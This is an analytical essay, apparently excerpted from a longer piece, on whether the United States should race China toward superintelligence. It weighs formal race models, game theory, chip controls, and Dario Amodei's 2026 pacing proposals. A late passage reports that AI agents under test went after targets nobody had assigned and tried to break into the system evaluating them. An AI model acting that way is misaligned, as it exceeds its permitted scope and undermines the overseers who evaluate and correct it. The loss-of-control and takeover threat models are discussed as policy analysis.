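After the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme in November 2024, effective altruists argued online about whether racing was worth the risk, a question the formula can clarify. One participant thought that pushing for an arms race was bad even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, would be hard. Another replied that supporters of racing mostly believe AI aligned with China's values would be about as bad as a catastrophic failure of alignment. If they are right, a 5% risk is worth taking whenever China has more than a 5% chance of getting such AI. In a further comment, someone called that belief unreasonable because China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good experiences.

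This is a disagreement about *h*. In the simplest version of the case, racing ends in loss of control if alignment is hard, and restraint avoids it. If alignment is easy, nobody loses control either way. If racing also removes the risk of lock-in altogether, it has an expected loss of 5%, and restraint has an expected loss of *q* × *h*, where *q* is the chance of lock-in. Someone who sets *h* at 1 should race if *q* is above 5%, as the reply says. That threshold rises to about 14% if *h* is 0.37, and to 50% if *h* is 0.1.

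Both participants also left something out. The hawk's case depends on how much a race would reduce China's chance of getting there first, which could be much less than the chance itself. If China had a 6% chance and American racing halved it, the gain would be three points, too little to justify a 5% risk even with *h* at 1. But the 5% may overstate how much risk racing adds, because restraint might not prevent a catastrophe if alignment is hard. If the extra time had only a 50% chance of leading to a solution, racing would add 2.5 points to the risk.

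### What war adds

A race could raise the risk of war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Both countries might also enter a war believing that they would win it, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and one country might have secretly hacked the other's systems.

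*Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI made it easier to find submarines and missile launchers, every nuclear power would have to worry about losing its weapons in a surprise attack. Leaders would then have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and might fire too soon. This could happen even if Fearon is right that such an attack would fail, because leaders might still fear that it would succeed. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

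Also, fear of superintelligence may not lead to war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. But Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence won't prepare for losing control of it.

To add war to the formula, let *w* be the chance of a major war multiplied by the share of the future's value that it would destroy. The expected loss becomes

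*w* + (1 − *w*) × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q* × *h*].

Suppose the chance of a major war is 5% with racing and 1% with restraint, and keep the other numbers from the first example. If the war would be as bad as extinction, racing is better only if *h* is above 0.45, up from 0.27. If the war would destroy a fifth of the future's value, the threshold rises only to 0.31. At an *h* of 0.37, whether racing is better depends on how well humanity would recover from a nuclear war.

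Restraint might not be more peaceful than racing. If China pulled clearly ahead, it might be more willing to attack Taiwan, and if the United States thought it was losing, it might attack China's data centres. Hawks see preventing such attacks as one of the main purposes of an American lead.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the assumptions that seem to justify it also make it extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They then ask what such governments would do.

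Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, they conclude that China might attack the data centres before an American project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only in three situations:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
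- Washington hides how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, for the same reasons that China could hardly hide a project of that size.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it needn't risk an attack. But a race that close leaves the United States no time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the results and has more reason to attack if they can't. Concentrating the project in a few guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

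If the United States gets through these dangers, it still has to control the AI it has built. An AI system would have to be stronger than every army and every rival AI system to give one country a decisive advantage. That probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Control is most likely to fail during such a jump, because safety methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working and there is little time to invent new ones. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to stage a coup at home.

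The country that wins therefore has to avoid a war, a loss of control and a coup. If it had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, it would avoid all three only about half the time.

This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against people who expect AI to improve gradually, because they have no reason to expect a sudden jump or a desperate attack. But they also have little reason to want a crash programme, since a country slightly behind could catch up. Katzke and Futerman also say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does not by itself count against chip controls.

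### How competition wears down safety

The first example simply assumed that racing would raise the chance of losing control by five points. *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to expect some increase. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which help only if the developer can stop when a system fails. A company or country under too much pressure from rivals to stop will carry on even after learning that its AI is dangerous.

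Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study, and that it could do some of the safety research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but in 2024 it disbanded the team responsible, which had reportedly not received the 20% of computing power it was promised. This shows how easily a company under competitive pressure can neglect safety, though it doesn't show that the plan was unworkable.

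Even if alignment were completely solved as a technical problem, the dangers of a coup and a preventive war would remain. Societies could also gradually hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take back control. Preventing these outcomes depends on laws, negotiations and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competitors give up safety to win. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it, so people at a leading longtermist institution were warning about AI races nine years before the chip controls.

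In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

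How far it goes depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team therefore doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The model then finds the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety. In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With *n* teams whose capabilities fall between 0 and *μ*, the chance of disaster is

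1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *e* × *n*. Danger rises with enmity and with the number of teams. It falls as *μ* grows, because skill then matters more and cutting corners gains less. Setting *μ* at 1 in the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
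| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The model leaves out almost everything about real AI development, so its percentages are not forecasts. But its result about enmity matters a great deal for premise 5, because enmity is the same quantity as *h* from one competitor's point of view. A hawk who says that Chinese lock-in would be as bad as extinction is saying that *e* is 1. That belief makes the race seem most worth winning, but in the model it also leads competitors to take the biggest risks. Beijing has its own value of *e*, and American talk of lasting dominance could raise it.

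The other surprising result is that teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. If this were true of real countries, it would be a reason to keep progress secret.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later showed that the result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, open information can make the race safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help at least in the early, uncertain stages, but warns against relying too heavily on any single model.

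In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money right away, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Willingness to take risks did not fully explain participants' choices. They also responded to what their opponent did, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. The risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas losing control of AI would harm everyone. Governments also have advisers and more time to think, so the experiment is better evidence about how a race feels to its participants than about how the US or Chinese government would behave.

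### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who consider a race inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Neither can trust the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own.

In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases hares gets nothing. Cooperation can last because neither hunter gains by leaving while the other stays, but it can break down if either doubts that the other will stay.

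*Against racing to AGI* starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs one at a time until the game becomes a stag hunt. The table shows a country's payoffs in each case, with those from Katzke and Futerman in the last row.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
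| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The case for restraint depends mostly on the increase from 3 to 5. Without it, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. So in these tables, the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize are not enough to make restraint the sensible choice unless cooperation also brings large benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war.

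The payoffs also determine how much trust each country needs. With those from *The Manhattan Trap*, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. With the final payoffs from *Against racing to AGI*, that chance must be more than one in three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

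But this depends on the size of the payoffs, and *Against racing to AGI* warns readers to trust only their order. In both sets of payoffs, a country that holds back alone does only one point worse than if both had raced. A hawk would say the gap is far larger, because the country would be at Beijing's mercy. If we change the payoff for holding back alone in *The Manhattan Trap* from 0 to −20, a country should hold back only if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will too. The game is still a stag hunt, but a nervous government would probably race.

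In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take the argument about self-interest further and suggest that it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung worked on this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement among these critics is weaker evidence than it appears. Katzke and Futerman had reached a similar view separately.

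### Can the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's reply to all this is that a country well ahead can afford to slow down at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues give him some support. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity. To see why, call the lead *D*. The team in second place can catch up only by choosing a safety level of *s* − *D*, so its AI would then work with that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader is secure as long as catching up is no better than losing, and the two are equal when

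*s* = *D* / *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity at 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving enmity to 0.5 would lower that chance to 40%. Safety therefore depends on both the lead, which hawks tend to stress, and enmity, which their critics tend to stress. A policy that widens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces safety from 0.5 to about 0.44.

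The effect on risk also depends on how a country gets its lead. Chip controls can widen the lead without requiring domestic developers to do less safety work, but a crash programme might gain it by giving up the safety work that the lead was supposed to make possible. *Against racing to AGI* counts slowing a competitor as part of racing, but most of its arguments are about going too fast, so they apply much more to a crash programme than to chip controls.

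The model also assumes that the leader wants to be as safe as its lead allows. Rendall and colleagues doubt this of the present US government, which has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but, in their view, shown little concern for alignment. A president might use a lead to win sooner, or to gain more from winning. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the US gaining a large lead without provoking China, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead long enough for careful safety work is also long enough to frighten China into an attack.

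### What if China does not hold back?

*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. It argues that such certainty is unrealistic, partly because American behaviour affects China's. That is probably right, but a government still has to decide what to do when it is unsure.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state in such a position could sensibly choose a terrible risk. In their example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will go ahead, because the risk is lower.

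A longtermist need not agree. Suppose Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Stopping then has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*h*), which is less than 10% if *h* is below about 0.44. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials will instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

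The expected-loss formula can also include China's response. For racing, we keep the earlier assumptions of a 15% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of lock-in if people keep control, and we again leave out war. If both countries hold back, we assume the chance of losing control falls to 5% and the chance of lock-in stays at 10%. If the United States holds back but China races, we assume the chance of losing control is 14%, because a Chinese project could also escape control, and the chance of lock-in is 40%. The table shows how likely China must be to reciprocate for restraint to be the better choice for the United States.

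| How bad lock-in is (*h*) | Chance of Chinese restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.37 | 47% |
| 1 | 73% |

Someone who thinks lock-in is as bad as extinction needs to be very confident that Beijing would reciprocate an American pause before favouring one, but a little confidence is enough if they think lock-in is a tenth as bad. China has no visible crash programme, which makes reciprocation more likely. But China is currently behind and short of chips, and it might behave differently if an American pause gave it a chance to win.

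The United States could also hold back for as long as China did. If China cheated, the United States would lose some time, but less than under an unconditional pause. *Against racing to AGI* considers MAIM, the threat of mutual sabotage, and suggests that it might provide more time. But if data centres became too secure to hack, only the threat of a missile strike would remain. As algorithms improved, powerful AI would also become easier to build without a large data centre, so the threat could work only for a while.

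### Could each side check on the other?

A US promise to hold back as long as China does is useful only if Washington can tell whether China is holding back. Arms control often fails because this kind of checking is difficult. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that a country must reveal enough of its military programme to prove that it is keeping its word, but not so much that inspectors learn how to defeat the country. When no level of openness meets both conditions, countries may prefer an arms race.

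Katzke and Futerman expect this to make a treaty on AI in general unworkable, because the same systems have civilian and military uses and will soon be everywhere. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. Building it would currently take enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no country's economy depends on it yet. Countries could keep their largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see few secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could also help verify compliance.

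A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or serving millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman accept that an agreement would be harder to check if developers learned to train a superintelligence across many small sites or with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that depends on counting large data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail. Those years could still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer.

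The least cautious developer is another problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between the United States and China would have to bind companies in both countries and, eventually, developers everywhere else. Most of the 72 projects had no realistic chance of reaching superintelligence with the computing power of the time, so the two governments could start with far fewer.

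Rival countries can cooperate in some ways without inspections. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think countries could share AI safety research in the same way, even if every attempt at a treaty fails.

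A hawk might object that this would also help Beijing keep control of the AI it needs for a permanent dictatorship, but under the formula, the added risk would probably be small. If shared research cut the chance of losing control in a race from 15% to 10% and left *q* at 10%, the overall chance of lock-in would rise from 8.5% to 9%. Even with *h* at 1, the expected loss would fall from 23.5% to 19%. The objection would be stronger if the research also made Chinese AI more capable, because *q* would then rise too, though it would have to reach about 15% to cancel the benefit.

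## Can the United States slow AI down and widen its lead over China at once?

Dario Amodei had argued since 2024 that the United States should keep China short of AI chips. In September 2026 he also asked the American AI industry to slow down. He fears both authoritarian lock-in and loss of control over AI, so he wants a wide lead over China and more time to make AI safe. The United States could probably have some of each. On current estimates, if China kept up its own pace, the United States could delay by roughly a year before China caught up, but delaying that long would leave hardly any lead.

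### From warmongers to traitors

In 2023 Jacob Davis accused longtermists of pushing the White House into a new cold war. By late 2025 people with similar views faced the opposite charge, that they were helping China win. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety regulation, complained that opponents of regulation called people like him "traitors" for even considering it. He answered them in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

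David Sacks, a prominent opponent who was Trump's AI czar at the time, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The people accused tended to support both chip controls, which hold China back, and safety rules for American companies. Davis objected to the controls and Sacks to the safety rules, so each accusation fits half of what these people wanted. But Sacks also wanted to relax the controls, and Alexander found it odd that some of the people warning most loudly about losing to China were happy to sell it chips.

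Alexander did not deny being a hawk, and he took credit for much of what Davis had alleged. He wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who understands what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it. He also pointed to an article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, that held effective altruists in Washington responsible for some of the strongest bills to preserve American supremacy in AI. His response is weak evidence of the movement's influence, though, because he was defending it against a charge of disloyalty and had a strong reason to stress its patriotism.

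### What would safety rules cost?

Alexander's main argument was about money. He started from an estimate that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one or two years. He then estimated the cost of two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

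Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests, and Alexander guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Even if the tests cost OpenAI $25 million, that would be at most a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which he estimated at $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and added complexity would raise the cost closer to 1% of training. He allowed another 1% for the next demands on the list, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% rise in costs would cut the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

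Amodei's guess that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by three-quarters each year lets us convert a cost increase into a delay. If he is right, a 2% increase sets a developer back by about five days, and a 10% increase by less than a month. Alexander conceded that ten rules costing 10% each might change the outcome of a close race. Together they would double the cost of training, a delay of six months, which is nearly the whole current gap between the two countries' best models.

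Chip sales matter far more. Alexander cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed the sales that Nvidia wanted.

He also thought some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. He worried instead about rules like a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI for discrimination every year. China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, and a law like that could slow the adoption of AI across the American economy.

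This argument convincingly answers the claim that publishing a safety policy will let China overtake the United States in AI, but only because the rules burden AI companies so little. Alexander granted that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that the worry about China would then be relevant. Less than a year later, the head of a leading AI company was asking for a slowdown.

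### Amodei's two essays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued for stricter rules but not yet for a slower pace. He proposed regulating powerful AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each model for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He thought AI might one day need controls like those on nuclear materials, but warned against acting before the evidence justified it.

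The essay's section on geopolitics develops his earlier idea of an entente, a coalition that denies chips to its rivals. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, and other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He thanked Jason Matheny, among others, for comments on his drafts. Three years earlier, Davis had named Matheny as one of the longtermists behind the chip controls.

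NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* reports that in July Amodei repeated his fear that authoritarian governments would use AI to gain "permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people more deeply. He also claimed that China could not build more powerful models than America's without American chips.

Two developments then changed his mind about the pace. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing also attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei stressed that the agents had gone after targets nobody had given them and had tried to break into the system evaluating them. He expected that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with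 the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

The forecast is Amodei's guess, but the attack matters for the argument about China. Most earlier estimates of the chance of losing control relied on theory and surveys. In this attack, AI agents from a leading American company acted against people's wishes on a large scale.

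Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies follow the safety practices they claim to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Such an agreement between competitors may be illegal without the US government's permission, so this step needs an exemption from antitrust law. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the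 SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought barely possible.

In the same essay he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smugglers and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", almost the same phrase Jake Sullivan used three weeks before the 2022 chip controls.

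Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, but it did not commit to slowing down. Infobae's writer called the commitment serious but noted that it only lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does, while any slowdown depends on somebody else. Even access for evaluators has proved hard to deliver. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in December that AI companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of what an employee would see, to protect their intellectual property.

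### Is the plan a contradiction?

The day after the essay came out, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argued that it was contradictory because Amodei warned that AI could escape human control but also wanted the United States to have far more of it than anyone else. Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asked why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

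The two aims are logically consistent, because the lead depends on China's pace as well as America's. If the United States slowed down by three months and its chip controls slowed China by six, American developers would have more time for safety and a wider lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made much the same point in 2024 when he proposed to "cash in" part of a lead to do safety work. Amodei would presumably answer Bauschard's question about control by saying that the extra time is for ensuring it.

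A better criticism is that Amodei hasn't said how much of his resistance to stopping is about China. In a second essay on pacing, published by early December 2026, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first. Alexander had asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, and Mowshowitz repeated the request. If he would, China is the obstacle, and a treaty could change his mind. Mowshowitz suspects he wouldn't, in which case his reasons are the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and China's actions wouldn't make much difference to his position.

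Amodei also faces critics who fear AI as much as he does and think his tone does harm. One of them, Mowshowitz, supports chip controls and the three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass to tighten them. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of Amodei's January essay, he doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes. The United States could withhold chips from China without telling China's leaders that they are the greatest danger to the world.

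### Does slowing down spend the lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, buy training materials for much less once they are a few months old, and sometimes steal secrets. The article calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Opponents of a slowdown usually imagine instead that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake the United States.

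Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress estimated that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Without distillation, then, China would be about twice as far behind.

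These figures allow a rough test of Amodei's hope for an "extra year or two". The table shows how much of the lead would remain if China kept its own work at the same pace and following the Americans always closed half of the gap.

| Extra time the United States takes | Lead over what China could build without following | Lead if following still wins back half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
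| 3 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | About 2 weeks |
| 24 months | China is 11 months ahead | China is ahead |

An extra year would use up nearly all of the US lead, and two years would put China well ahead. If Washington could stop Chinese companies from following entirely, the United States could take an extra six and a half months and keep today's lead. On these numbers, it could not take longer and keep that lead unless chip controls also widened the gap in compute. The numbers are uncertain, though. If Amodei's guess about training costs is right, a 16-fold advantage would be worth up to two years, so the United States could take an extra year and still be up to a year ahead of what China could build without following.

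ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. One is to limit what companies can use, such as compute or AI that does research. Because each step up in ability takes several times more compute, giving some up shrinks the lead less than people expect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, American companies could give up half of theirs and lose only a little over three months of their lead, but they would also slow down by only that much. A measure gains only as much time for safety as it takes from the lead, unless it also slows China or the companies give the spare chips to safety researchers.

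The other way is to finish models at the usual speed but test them for longer before releasing them. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each model back for six more, Chinese developers have six months' less progress to learn from and the true gap hardly changes. The author accepts that this isn't pacing, since it doesn't slow the growth of capability. Longer testing would help against criminals who misuse released models, but it would do much less about the danger that alarmed Amodei that summer, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test rather than serving customers.

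Holding back releases and blocking distillation may also add the same months to the American lead, so there is a risk of counting them twice. Anthropic says its latest safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, China is already losing most of what it gained by distillation, and holding back releases would take away little more.

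The calculation assumes that AI research continues at roughly its present speed. If China built AI that made its research ten times faster while the United States had agreed not to, China would make 13 months of progress in about 40 days. So the restraint Amodei most wants, a speed limit on self-improving AI, is also the most dangerous one to observe alone. The United States could safely go first only while China was still some way from automating AI research.

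Trump believes the American lead is larger than these estimates. He said in September that it was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. He took this as a reason not to slow down. But a two-year lead would allow a much longer slowdown than a seven-month lead, so Trump's figure supports Amodei's plan better than Sacks's figure does.

### How Washington and Beijing responded

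Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. Trump rejected it within a day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after meeting Xi later that month, Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He didn't want to share much with China either, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

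Others in Washington thought Amodei was asking for too little. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who had written that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

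Chinese state media focused on the measures against China. The Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Alberto quotes the newspaper accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and to preserve American dominance.

China Daily, another state newspaper, argued that the companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. It added that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. This complaint has some force but is a little unfair, because Amodei's plan ends with an agreement that includes China, though only after the democracies have settled the rules among themselves.

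The same China Daily article supported the planned AI safety talks with Washington and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. State media say what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, which in this case was evidently that it disliked Amodei's terms but would still talk.

### Can a country bargain with a rival it is holding back?

The two governments announced their talks on 25 and 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. They would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would continue "in November". Trump calls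 all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the American name does not mean that the two governments are discussing AI far beyond human ability.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to mean the two presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the exchange took place on time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the US side of the dialogue and had discussed it with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. In a speech shortly before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use it to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

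The rule on rented chips came out three days before the presidents met. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. So Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he was arranging the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, but Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

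The next day Bessent announced the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*) and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations. But no written statement from the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has said publicly what counts as a "major" action or how either country would check on the other. Seven weeks earlier the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

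These events show that holding China back doesn't stop it from talking, or from agreeing to things that require no sacrifice. Neither country wants a machine to start a war by mistake, and each benefits from a warning if the other's AI agents escape control. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and described staying ahead as a separate matter on which the United States would not give way.

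A speed limit would be harder to agree on, because it would ask China to give up its chance of catching up. Amodei replies that a large lead gives the United States leverage. The Cold War offers some support for this, since Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed the 1972 missile treaty. But the Soviet Union already had the missiles that the treaty limited, whereas chip controls deny China what a deal on AI would cover.

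For its leverage to work, the United States also has to offer China something. The coalition in Amodei's June essay would share chips with any country that met its standards, but those standards rule out the surveillance and repression by which the Communist Party protects its rule. Chinese leaders could get the chips only by governing differently, which they would probably see as a demand for surrender. A narrower offer might do better, such as some relief from the chip controls in return for inspections of China's largest data centres. The United States would then be accepting a smaller lead in exchange for a slower race, and Amodei's call for a lead "as large as possible" leaves little room for that trade.

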